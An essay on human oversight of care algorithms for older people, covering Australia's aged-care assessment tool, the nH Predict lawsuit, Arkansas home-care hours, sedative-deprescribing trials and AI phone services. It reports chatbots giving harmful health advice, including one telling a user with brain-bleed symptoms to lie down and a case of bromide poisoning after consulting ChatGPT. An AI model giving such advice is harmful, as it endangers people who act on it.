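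The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life. His doubt calls into question the department's claim to assessors that the restriction rested on clear legal guidance. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Letting assessors override the software would help less if some of them were unqualified, so the department would also need to check their qualifications.

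Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public had no adequate explanation of how it turned answers into results. A year earlier, an official using the term differently had written that the tool was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Regression equations are simple enough for experts to check, but the experts need access to them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

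The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. The Ombudsman's findings are strong evidence that nobody at the assessment could correct an error, but they give little indication of how many errors there were.

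A Senate committee was examining Support at Home as a whole. The Senate ordered the inquiry three days after the programme began, according to the Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*. The committee's interim report, published in November 2026, made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, which summarises a report by the broadcaster ABC, says senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate people's needs. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

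In a commentary in Aged Care Insite, an expert argues that each of the 11 tools has its own error rate and that combining the tools compounds the errors. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The commentary's stronger objection is that no study has examined how well the integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need and what happens to them. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and co-payments among the features of the programme that too often accelerate older people's decline. It is difficult to separate the tool's contribution from the others.

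The government has conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that the government will spend A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm. The government has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

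### An insurer's predictions

In the United States, a dispute over software called nH Predict concerns staff who may be able to overrule it in theory but not in practice. The insurer UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public health insurance for older Americans. After a hospital stay, these plans may pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home. nH Predict, developed by a company that UnitedHealth later bought, compares the patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need this care.

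The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Other patients joined the case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Gene Lokken, one of the two who died, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment too early. It also alleges that managers expected employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the predictions.

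UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide on coverage. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. If so, staff are free to disagree with the software. But if the plaintiffs are right about the 1% target, an employee could hardly depart from a predicted 20-day stay by even one day.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed two contract claims to proceed. The plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could argue that relying on software instead broke the contract. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

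The complaint says that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed and calls this the tool's error rate, which is misleading because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It also estimates that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, about two in every thousand people denied care would appeal and nearly all of them would win, but nobody would know how many of the other 998 denials should also have been reversed.

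Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that they may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. Insurers therefore may not end someone's care solely because of a prediction drawn from other patients. The rule is hard to enforce because an employee can copy the predicted end date and cite the patient's circumstances as the reason.

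### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, paid for help at home for older people and younger adults with physical disabilities. Until 2016, nurses had discretion over how many hours each person received. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers, and each group received a set number of hours. Nurses still visited and asked the questions but could no longer adjust the hours.

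Some people received more help than before, while others received much less. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. A nurse with discretion could have restored some of those hours immediately, but under the new rules Dobbs and others needed lawyers.

The legal aid lawyers who challenged the system found mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. A nurse who knew that a woman had cerebral palsy might have noticed that her hours looked too low, but she could not have traced this to a fault in the code. An override would have let the nurse help only that woman, and everyone else affected by the same fault would have depended on their own nurse to notice.

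In 2018, an Arkansas state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the state had not properly notified the public of the change. The ruling was about procedure, so it does not show that nurses had allotted the hours better. The state later adopted a different method.

### Four tests of a real power to override

One can use four questions to judge whether a human reviewer has real power over the result:

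1. Does she have the authority to change it?
2. Can she see the reasons for it?
3. Can she disagree without being punished?
4. Does the older person have a workable appeal if she fails to correct it?

| Test | Integrated Assessment Tool | nH Predict | Arkansas algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | None for ongoing home support | Yes, according to UnitedHealth; not in practice, according to the plaintiffs | None |
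| Visible reasons | Partly; more since October 2026 | Plaintiffs allege that the insurer withheld the tool's reports from patients and their doctors | Few; faults came to light in court |
| Penalties for disagreeing | Department monitors overrides and raises them with contractors | Plaintiffs allege discipline and dismissal | Nurses had no decision left to make |
| Workable appeal | Many decided reviews succeed, but few people seem to ask | Plaintiffs allege that most appeals succeed but hardly anyone appeals | Hearings, but notices explained little |

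None of the three arrangements clearly passes all four tests. Australia and Arkansas openly took away staff's authority to overrule the software. At UnitedHealth, staff allegedly kept that authority but risked their jobs if they used it. That would be harder for an outsider to discover, because the written policy could look proper. A regulator would have to examine how often employees depart from the predictions and what happens to those who do.

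In Australia, assessors face no known personal penalties. The override function stayed in the software for the short-term programmes, and the department planned to monitor its use and discuss unsuitable uses with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. But the organisations hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, so they have good reason to discourage their assessors from using the function even in doubtful cases.

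An older person who is unhappy with her level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department for a review. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* reports that about 800 people had done so by late March 2026. Aged Care Guide's figures on outcomes include 92 decisions affirmed, 132 changed or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 requests with no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on, but only 24% of all these requests led to such a change.

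The 59% shows that errors occur, but it is not an error rate, and neither is the 90% in the nH Predict complaint. It is also unclear why so many people withdrew. Some may have received what they wanted another way, and others may have found the process too tiring.

Few people seem to ask for a review. If assessments continued at the pace of 2024–25, about 80,000 took place in the first five months, so roughly one person in a hundred asked. Suppose that 5% of results were wrong. Even if every request came from someone with a wrong result, four out of five people with wrong results would not have asked. Someone with dementia who lives alone is particularly unlikely to write to the department within 28 days.

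A review may not fix the problem either. Reviewers can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but if the same rules bind them, they cannot give the man with the falls a higher level when every answer is right. The government's new procedure for exceptional circumstances might help him, depending on how much freedom the department gives the people who decide these cases. The Ombudsman doubts that it will be enough.

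Assessors also have to deliver decisions they may disagree with. An older person who receives too little help is likely to blame the assessor who asked the questions, so the assessor's position resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. An assessor who can neither change nor fully explain a result provides little oversight, even though she is present at every assessment.

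### Consistency and discretion

The Australian government's main argument for removing the override is fairness. If assessors can change the result, two people with the same needs may receive different funding because one assessor is more generous than the other. The department says the algorithm gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same level. According to The Medical Republic, Rae also argues that the old system misallocated A$4 billion.

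This concern is legitimate, because professionals who are free to override software do so at very different rates, as with the medication alerts, and the differences often have little to do with the patient. An assessor may also favour people she likes, or those whose relatives argue most forcefully. A retired lawyer with a persistent daughter could easily get more help than a shy widow who says she does not want to be a bother.

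Overrides would also affect the budget. An assessor sees the person she is assessing but not the others in the queue, so she would probably raise funding more often than lower it. Head Topics reports that more than 390,000 people were receiving ongoing packages on 30 June 2026 and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. Moving up one level adds an average of about A$9,600 a year to a package. If overrides raised one package in ten by one level, they would cost roughly A$375 million a year, and if the budget stayed the same, people in the queue would wait longer.

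But the algorithm gives people the same result only if they have the same answers, which any formula can do. Two assessors can disagree about whether the man of 84 can wash without help, and the algorithm then assigns him different levels. To find out how consistent the system is, one would need to have two assessors independently assess the same people and compare the results.

A formula can also be consistently wrong. An assessor who underestimates the effects of Parkinson's disease harms only the people she assesses, while a formula that underestimates them leaves everyone with the disease with too little care. This makes the faults in Arkansas's software more serious than a nurse's occasional misjudgement. However, the government can correct a formula once for everybody, while it would have to retrain many assessors one by one.

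The A$4 billion is difficult to interpret without knowing what Rae counts as a correct allocation. If he means the allocation that the new algorithm would have made, the figure is only valid if the algorithm is right, which is in dispute. Even if the old system did misallocate that much, that would show that the old assessments were unreliable, but not that a new system works better without an override.

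Favouritism remains after the override is removed, because the advantage shifts to people who can use the appeal process. They are likely to be the same people who would have persuaded a sympathetic assessor. A shy widow loses more from this change than a retired lawyer, because an assessor who noticed how badly she was coping could have raised her level without being asked.

The government could allow overrides and still limit inconsistency. It could require assessors to give written reasons and get a colleague's approval, with a faster process for urgent cases. The department could publish how often each organisation overrides the algorithm, and have experts check a random sample without knowing who made the decision. This would take time and money, but it would leave a record of each disagreement, which is missing when an assessor quietly adjusts her answers to get a higher level.

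Such a record would also help improve the algorithm. If assessors across the country kept raising the level for people with Parkinson's disease, the department would have good reason to suspect that the formula gave the disease too little weight. The department promises to monitor the algorithm's outcomes, but it cannot tell from the outcomes alone which ones assessors considered wrong. According to SocialMag, the Ombudsman found that the department had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

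The case for consistency is weaker for clinical advice than for funding. A higher funding level for one person can mean a longer wait for another, but a nurse who rejects a proposal to stop one resident's sleeping pill doesn't reduce anyone else's care. Two residents with the same prescription may also reasonably receive different treatment because one wants to stop and the other does not. A nursing home that applied Australia's rule to its medication software would therefore prevent nurses from acting on what they know about each resident, and gain little fairness.

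## What happens when advice goes directly to older people

A program could instead send its recommendations directly to the older person, since a nurse may miss a wrong recommendation, dismiss a good one, or lack the authority to correct either mistake. The older person would then see advice that a nurse might have dismissed, but nobody would have checked it first.

The evidence on direct advice is mixed. Lay people who consulted chatbots about symptoms did no better than people who used a search engine or other sources, whereas many older people who received a booklet about their sedatives stopped taking the drugs. The booklets contained fixed advice that experts had written and checked, so the trials show what good advice can achieve when it reaches older people, but not how well older people cope with an AI's mistakes.

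### Lay people and chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten short cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each case, using a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

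The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each discussed the cases with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full text of a case, they identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot was about as good at choosing a response, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

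In conversation with the models, participants often left out important facts the models needed to apply their knowledge, so the models named a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message was incomplete in 16. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

Even when a model named a relevant condition, the user's final answer seems to have included no relevant condition at least half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. They rejected good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate, so by the standard applied to nurses earlier, they added little as reviewers.

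The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each user saw only one answer and had no reason to suspect that it depended on her wording.

A care recommender would avoid some of these problems. The program in the sleeping-pill case reads the woman's record, so she does not have to know which facts matter, and it sends her one proposal instead of several possibilities. But the record may be wrong, and she still has to understand the proposal and judge whether it fits her.

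The study compared chatbots with web searches and other everyday sources, not with a nurse or doctor, so it cannot show how much worse it is to send advice directly to older people than to send it through a professional. Participants were paid £2.25 to judge written cases rather than their own symptoms. Someone with real chest pain knows more about her symptoms and has stronger reasons to get the answer right, but she may be too frightened to think clearly.

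The models date from 2024, and newer ones are more capable. A model that asks better questions could recover some of the lost information. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better models will help real users, and they found that standard tests don't predict this well. Scores on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did with a model. When another language model played the patient, it chose the right response in 57.3% of cases, compared with 43.0% for the human participants.

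It is also uncertain how well the results apply to older people. The researchers wanted the sample to mirror the UK's adult population, so it presumably included some people over 65, but the main results do not cover them separately. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and could hold a typed conversation in English. The opening survey asked about education, internet use and medical expertise, but apparently not about frailty or memory. The sample probably included almost no one with dementia.

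### Harm from following a chatbot

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the best-known report of harm, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut out table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. Long exposure to bromide can cause bromism, a form of poisoning. According to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, he arrived at the emergency department with hallucinations and claimed that his neighbour was poisoning him.

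A single poisoning proves that such harm can happen, but it is little help in estimating the risk to each user when so many people ask chatbots about their health. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, did so at least once a month. There are probably many more injuries than published cases, because journals prefer unusual ones. If an older woman stopped her sleeping pill abruptly on a chatbot's advice, slept badly for a week and then fell, her doctor might never learn that a chatbot was involved.

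It is also unclear how much the chatbot was at fault in this case. It could have correctly named bromide as a chemical substitute for chloride, for instance in a cleaning product, and the reader could have wrongly applied this to food. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises newspaper headlines for sensationalising a less dramatic journal article. Still, a pharmacist would surely have refused to approve the swap, so even a brief review would catch this error.

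Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, referred reporters to its terms of service, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This clause may protect the company, but it does little to protect a user who has not read it. OpenAI also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. If a user follows that prompt, a professional sees the advice before the user acts on it.

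Some patients check a chatbot's advice with a doctor without being prompted. On a blog published by Johns Hopkins Medicine, a doctor in training describes a patient whose chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The patient brought it to the appointment, where the doctor could explain what the number meant. The chatbot's error did little harm because the patient asked before acting, and the doctor thought the chatbot had made the patient more engaged in their own care. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the danger of direct advice depends heavily on whether people check it with someone.

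### Printed advice about sedatives

The best evidence for advising older people directly comes from EMPOWER, a Canadian trial whose participants were much like the woman with the sleeping pill. *Reduction of Inappropriate Benzodiazepine Prescriptions Among Older Adults Through Direct Patient Education* (Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues, 2014) reports on the trial, which recruited 303 people aged 65 to 95 from 30 pharmacies around Montreal. On average, they had taken benzodiazepines for about ten years, mostly for insomnia or anxiety.

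Participants at half of the pharmacies received an eight-page booklet by post. It named the reader's own drug and explained its risks, described other treatments, and included stories of people who had stopped. A picture chart showed how to reduce the dose over 21 weeks, from whole pills to halves and then quarters. The booklet used simple language and large print, and included a request for readers to discuss the plan with their doctor or pharmacist.

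Six months later, 27% of those who had received the booklet had stopped taking benzodiazepines, compared with 5% of the others. Another 11% had reduced their dose by at least a quarter, compared with 6% of the others.

Of 123 recipients interviewed, 62% had discussed stopping with a doctor or pharmacist, and 58% had tried to stop. Among those who tried, 42% had withdrawal symptoms such as insomnia or anxiety, but nobody reported a major adverse effect that required hospital treatment.

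Among the 52 people who did not try, the most common reason was discouragement from a doctor or pharmacist (17 people). Professionals can therefore block advice even when it reaches the patient first. The researchers had no contact with the doctors, so it is unclear how often the doctors were right to object. Some objected because they had seen no ill effects in their patient, which is weak evidence that a drug is safe.

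Nine of the 38 people who stopped and gave an interview had spoken to neither a doctor nor a pharmacist. They had a slow schedule designed by experts, and going without those conversations seems to have done no serious harm. If a program had instead told them to stop at once, those nine would have had nobody to correct it.

EMPOWER also helps to check the earlier example, in which an older person deciding alone rejects 40% of the good recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones. In the trial, 42% of the people interviewed did not try to stop, which is close to the example's 40%, though some may have had good reasons. The trial can't be used to check the 20% figure, because the booklet contained no deliberate errors. Older people who readily follow good advice might follow bad advice just as readily.

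### Adding a letter to the doctor

*Effect of a Pharmacist-Led Educational Intervention on Inappropriate Medication Prescriptions* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2018) reports a later trial, D-PRESCRIBE, which tested a version of the shared route. The trial recruited 489 older people from 69 pharmacies in Quebec, all of whom were taking a sedative or another medicine that guidelines advise older people to avoid. In the intervention group, pharmacists gave each patient a brochure about the drug. The researchers also encouraged the pharmacists to send the patient's doctor a letter recommending that the patient stop taking it, with reasons and safer alternatives.

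After six months, 43% of patients in the intervention group had stopped the medicine, compared with 12% of those who received usual care. Among patients who took sedatives, the figures were 43% and 9%.

The letter's contribution is uncertain. Pharmacists sent it to the doctors of 145 of the 219 patients who completed the trial. Of those 145, 47.6% stopped the medicine, compared with 39.2% of the other patients. This 8-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −6 to 22). Pharmacists also chose which patients to send a letter for, and those who sent none had still received the template, which may have made them more supportive of the patient.

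A comparison of D-PRESCRIBE with EMPOWER suggests that informing the professionals helps. Among sedative users who did not try to stop, 10% in D-PRESCRIBE said a doctor or pharmacist had discouraged them, compared with 33% in EMPOWER. Among those who tried, 75% succeeded in D-PRESCRIBE and 54% in EMPOWER. But the trials took place several years apart, and D-PRESCRIBE included some newer sleeping pills, so the letter may not explain the whole difference.

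Neither D-PRESCRIBE nor EMPOWER shows that participants became healthier. Apart from withdrawal symptoms, D-PRESCRIBE recorded only adverse events that led to hospital treatment, and EMPOWER measured success by pharmacy records. On this point, the evidence for advising patients is no better than that from the trials with clinicians.

### From booklet to website

Humphreys, Hagedorn and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering*, turned the EMPOWER booklet into a website for American veterans. The site gave each user a tapering schedule based on their current dose and chosen start date. This makes it the closest of these interventions to a care recommender, although its advice was still fixed and written by experts.

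Of the 82 people given access to the website, 10 (12.2%) had stopped after six months, compared with 2 of the 79 others (2.5%). Because so few people stopped, the size of the effect is very uncertain (odds ratio 5.31, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 25.12). Anxiety, sleep and quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups.

The success rate was lower than in EMPOWER, but this does not show that websites work less well than paper. The participants were mostly men, with an average age of 62, and many had a disability. The trial also excluded anyone without a smartphone or tablet, so it provides no evidence about older people who cannot or do not want to use one.

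Advice by post may also help people sleep without pills. A Canadian trial compared two mailed packages with no intervention in 565 benzodiazepine users aged 65 or over. I.M. Matters' *Self-guided sleep intervention reduced sedative use, improved quality rest* (2024) reports that a package based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which changes habits and thoughts that disturb sleep, led to less sedative use and better sleep. In the sleeping-pill case, telling the woman only that her pill is dangerous would leave her insomnia untreated.

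### Frail people and people with dementia

EMPOWER and D-PRESCRIBE included many older people taking several medicines, but few of the people professional review is most meant to protect. Both trials excluded people diagnosed with dementia. EMPOWER also excluded residents of long-term care facilities, and D-PRESCRIBE excluded those in assisted living. Some EMPOWER participants did have mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking less severe than dementia. *Use of the EMPOWER brochure to deprescribe sedative-hypnotic drugs in older adults* (Martin and Tannenbaum, 2017) analyses their results.

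There is slightly more evidence on frailty. In D-PRESCRIBE, 27% of participants met the criteria for frailty, and their response did not differ significantly from that of other participants. In EMPOWER, the booklet raised the share of people who stopped by 29 percentage points in those under 80, but by only 11 points in those aged 80 or over (95% confidence interval −1 to 24). The difference between the age groups could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a woman of 82 will respond like the average participant.

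Results for people with dementia are less encouraging. *Deprescribing Central Nervous System-Active Medications Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults with Dementia* reports that recent large trials among people with dementia living at home failed to change the prescribing of high-risk medicines. Prescriptions fell in the paper's own small study, but that study was mainly meant to test whether such a programme was feasible.

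Letters may work poorly for people with dementia because the patient cannot carry out the plan and the relative who cares for them hesitates to change a drug that keeps them calm at night. *Results of Optimize* (Green, Bayliss and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which the brochure was therefore for carers as well as patients, while doctors received tip sheets. For many people with dementia, giving advice directly means in practice giving it to a relative. A trial showing that older people can taper their own pills provides little evidence about that situation.

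### AI that phones older people

Some AI services already talk to older people and pass their answers on to staff or relatives. The program starts the conversation and asks the questions, so it relies less on the older person knowing which symptoms matter.

*CareCall* (2020) describes an early service in South Korea and Japan. Twice a day, a program phoned people who had been in contact with COVID-19 patients and asked yes-or-no questions about fever and respiratory symptoms. A phone call suited older people, since only 37.8% of Koreans over 70 had a smartphone in 2018. In a case study in Seongnam, 0.9% of results were false positives, and there was one false negative.

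These figures suggest the program usually recorded symptoms correctly, but they don't show that the calls improved anyone's health. They are also hard to apply to elder care, because a question about fever has a clear answer, while a woman who has slowly become unsteady may honestly say she is fine.

Later systems allow freer conversation. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) presents a Korean program that phones senior citizens. In a sample dialogue, it asks whether the person is tired or sleepy during the day, then asks about her health. If the woman with the sleeping pill said she felt drowsy every morning, a nurse who read the record could connect the drowsiness with her medicine.

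Raters scored the dialogues for fluency, coherence, politeness and safety, among other things. But "safety" meant only that the program avoided hate speech, toxic or biased language and personally identifiable information, so a polite suggestion to take a second sleeping pill could have received full marks. Families who hear that researchers have tested such a service for safety should ask whether the tests covered harmful advice.

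Other work has different aims. *Talk2Care* (2023) uses a language model to help patients and health care providers exchange messages without being available at the same time. Several of the studies that *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025) draws on concern loneliness, reminiscence or why older people stop using smart speakers. Company may matter more to someone who lives alone than advice about medicines, but showing that a program reduces loneliness does not show that its health advice is sound.

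The arrangement also depends on someone reading the summaries. A nurse responsible for 200 people who each receive a daily call would need more than three hours a day to spend a minute on each summary. If the program showed her only the 5% of calls that it flagged as worrying, she would need about ten minutes, but she would not see the worrying calls that it failed to flag. Either way, she would learn of any bad advice only after the older person had heard it.

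### When there is no professional

Supporters of direct advice argue that critics are wrong to compare a chatbot with a careful nurse, because many older people have no nurse available. Bean and colleagues cite proposals to use chatbots as a first point of contact, to give more people access to medical expertise and relieve overburdened health services. They also note that medical experts disagree about these proposals, partly because of problems with oversight and liability.

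In the earlier model, if a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as a good one does good, the older person's own decisions are worth 140B, compared with 430B for the selective reviewer's and nothing if the advice never arrives. In that case, direct advice is better than no advice for someone who has no reviewer.

Direct advice is better for the whole population than professional review if professionals can review the advice for fewer than about a third of the people who need it (140 divided by 430) and the rest receive nothing. If a wrong recommendation does only twice as much harm as a good one does good, direct advice is better unless professionals reach more than about two thirds. But if wrong advice does more than 6.75 times as much harm, the older person is better off with no advice than with direct advice. The argument that direct advice reaches more people is therefore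 much stronger for a daily walk than for heart medicines, and weaker for frail people if mistakes hurt them more.

These numbers are invented, and the experimental evidence for the argument is mixed. In Bean's study, people who used chatbots did no better than the comparison group, who did roughly what people do when they have no professional to ask. So offering a chatbot to someone who already searches the web may add little, at least with 2024 models.

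Unrequested advice could add more, because a woman who does not suspect that her sleeping pill is risky will not search for its risks. The EMPOWER trial supports this, since its booklet reached people who had taken their pills for ten years on average. But everyone in the trial had a pharmacy and a prescription, and most of those who stopped consulted a professional. The trial therefore provides no evidence about people who have nobody to consult.

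It is also fairly rare for people on prescribed medicines to have no professional at all, since someone has to renew the prescription. Patients who seem to have none usually just lack a doctor with enough time to ask whether they still need the drug. A booklet that prompts them to ask this themselves makes better use of a short appointment. But someone with a new pain at night or a question about exercise may have nobody to ask until the next morning, or the next month.

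### Comparing the routes

Sedatives allow a rough comparison, because trials have tested advice about them with both patients and staff.

| Trial | Participants | Who received the advice | Stopped with the advice | Stopped without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPOWER | Aged 65 to 95, living at home | Patients, by post | 27% | 5% |
| D-PRESCRIBE (sedative users) | Aged 66 to 96, living at home | Patients, and in many cases their doctors | 43% | 9% |
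| EMPOWER-ED | Veterans, average age 62 | Patients, through a website | 12% | 3% |
| MedSafer, hospitals | Hospital patients aged 65 or over | Doctors and pharmacists; leaflets for patients | 40% | 20% |
| MedSafer, nursing homes | Residents with a median age of 84 | Prescribers | 17% (stopped or reduced) | 9% (stopped or reduced) |

On these figures, advice to patients seems to work at least as well as advice to staff, and advice to both may work best. Drawing on earlier trials, Martin and colleagues similarly argue that involving patients directly is more effective than letters to physicians or software alerts alone.

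However, the comparison is biased towards the direct route. EMPOWER enrolled only about 11% of the potentially eligible customers at its pharmacies, and people who volunteer for a study of medication safety may be unusually willing to change their medicines. The MedSafer trials studied people in hospitals or nursing homes, many of whom could not have managed a tapering chart. All five trials also tested advice that was mostly right, so they cannot show whether older people or professionals are better at rejecting wrong advice.

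To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to three groups and give the same AI recommendations to staff in the first, to older people in the second and to both in the third. No such trial seems to have appeared yet. The nearest is D-PRESCRIBE-AD, a trial for people with dementia. Its protocol, *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, planned three groups of 4,814 people each. In one, the patient and the doctor would both receive educational material by post, in another only the doctor would, and the third would receive usual care. This design can show what informing the patient adds, but it has no group in which only the patient receives the advice, and the material does not come from an AI.

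Another trial, at 415 sites, tested sending patients information before an operation and showing clinicians how their use of benzodiazepines in anaesthesia compared with that of their peers. HCPLive's *Current Interventions Fail to Reduce Benzodiazepine Use in Older Adults* reports that use of the drugs did not fall with either measure or with both together. Patients have little control over what an anaesthetist gives them, although they can refuse a pill at home. Direct advice probably helps little where older people cannot act on it, as in much of nursing home care.

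The missing trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that one route reduces the share of people who have a serious fall from 10% to 8%. That is fewer than were planned for D-PRESCRIBE-AD, so it is feasible. Researchers could not deliberately send wrong recommendations about real medicines, but they could show the same staff and older people written cases with planted errors and count how many each group rejects.

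## Consent, autonomy and ways to share the advice

The woman with the sleeping pill could still object to having the advice sent to a nurse instead of to her, even if a trial showed that nurses reject wrong recommendations more reliably than older people do. A program has used her own records to produce advice about her body, and a nurse decides whether she hears it. She is of sound mind, and she is the one who may fall if the nurse dismisses good advice.

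### The autonomy objection

The objection combines two complaints. The first is that staff are being paternalistic by keeping information from a competent adult for her own good. The second is that they are being ageist by doing so because she is old. One test for ageism is whether the same program would show its advice to a woman of 40. Software that checks prescriptions usually reports to doctors whatever the patient's age, so the practice may be paternalistic but is not ageist. A company that sends younger customers their own results but sends older customers' results to their carers would need a better reason than age.

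WHO's *Ageism in artificial intelligence for health* (2022) describes how designs that bypass older people come about. Developers often assume that older people are forgetful, rigid or uninterested in technology, leave them out of user tests, and then design for them instead of with them. WHO wants older people to be able to choose whether and how AI is used in their care, to withdraw their consent, and to contest an AI's recommendations through a health ministry's procedure or in court. It also wants humans to make the critical decisions, and here that human can be the older person instead of a staff member.

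The same policy brief contains an argument for reviewing AI advice. The data used to train AI often exclude older people, so a program may be less accurate for them. This is a good reason for review, but it concerns the program's weaknesses rather than the user's. It applies equally to a 40-year-old with a rare disease, and it would no longer hold once developers had tested the program on enough people over 80.

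Critics of overprotection also appeal to the dignity of risk, an idea Robert Perske set out in 1972 for people with intellectual disabilities. He argued that shielding people from every ordinary risk can damage their self-respect. In elder care, the idea supports letting a man of 84 walk to the shop without his frame if he knows he might fall. It is a weaker argument for showing him unchecked advice, because someone who follows a wrong recommendation believing it is right has not chosen that risk. A company that relies on this argument should at least tell users how often its program is wrong for people like them.

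### How unvetted advice differs from a diagnosis

In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. By the end of the 1970s, nearly all said they told them, and few people would defend the old practice today. Supporters of sending AI recommendations to professionals say that withholding a diagnosis is different, because a diagnosis is a conclusion a doctor is prepared to defend, while a program's unreviewed output is closer to a first guess. In the Dutch hospital, a physician and a pharmacist discarded more than half of the software's recommendations before speaking to patients, so a patient who saw the whole list would have received mostly advice that both considered unsuitable.

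This reply is convincing only while someone is checking the advice. If a proposal has sat unread for six weeks, it is still unvetted, but not knowing about it has given the woman no protection.

It also fails once staff act on the output. A nurse may put an alarm on a man's bed because of his fall-risk score. He may know that the score is wrong, for instance because it counts a fall that his late wife had, but he cannot correct it if he has never heard of it.

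A nurse's reason for rejecting advice matters too. If she rejects the proposal about the sleeping pill because the medication list is out of date, she is correcting a fact. But if her reason is that a woman of 82 should not have to go through withdrawal, she is deciding how much a few bad weeks matter compared with a lower risk of falling, and the woman is better placed to decide that. Professionals who review advice can also get into the habit of not telling patients about it. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians did not necessarily want to share AI results with patients.

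Since 2021, federal rules have generally required American hospitals to release test results without delay, so patients often read them before their doctor has commented. A patient can usually do little on her own about a measurement such as a potassium level, but if an AI recommends stopping a pill, she can stop taking it that evening.

### Knowing, seeing and acting

Arguments about autonomy often treat three questions as one: whether the older person may know that staff use AI in her care, whether she may see its advice, and whether she may act on the advice without staff. One can consistently hold that she should always know, should see most advice after a short review, and should be allowed to act alone on advice about walks but not about heart medicines.

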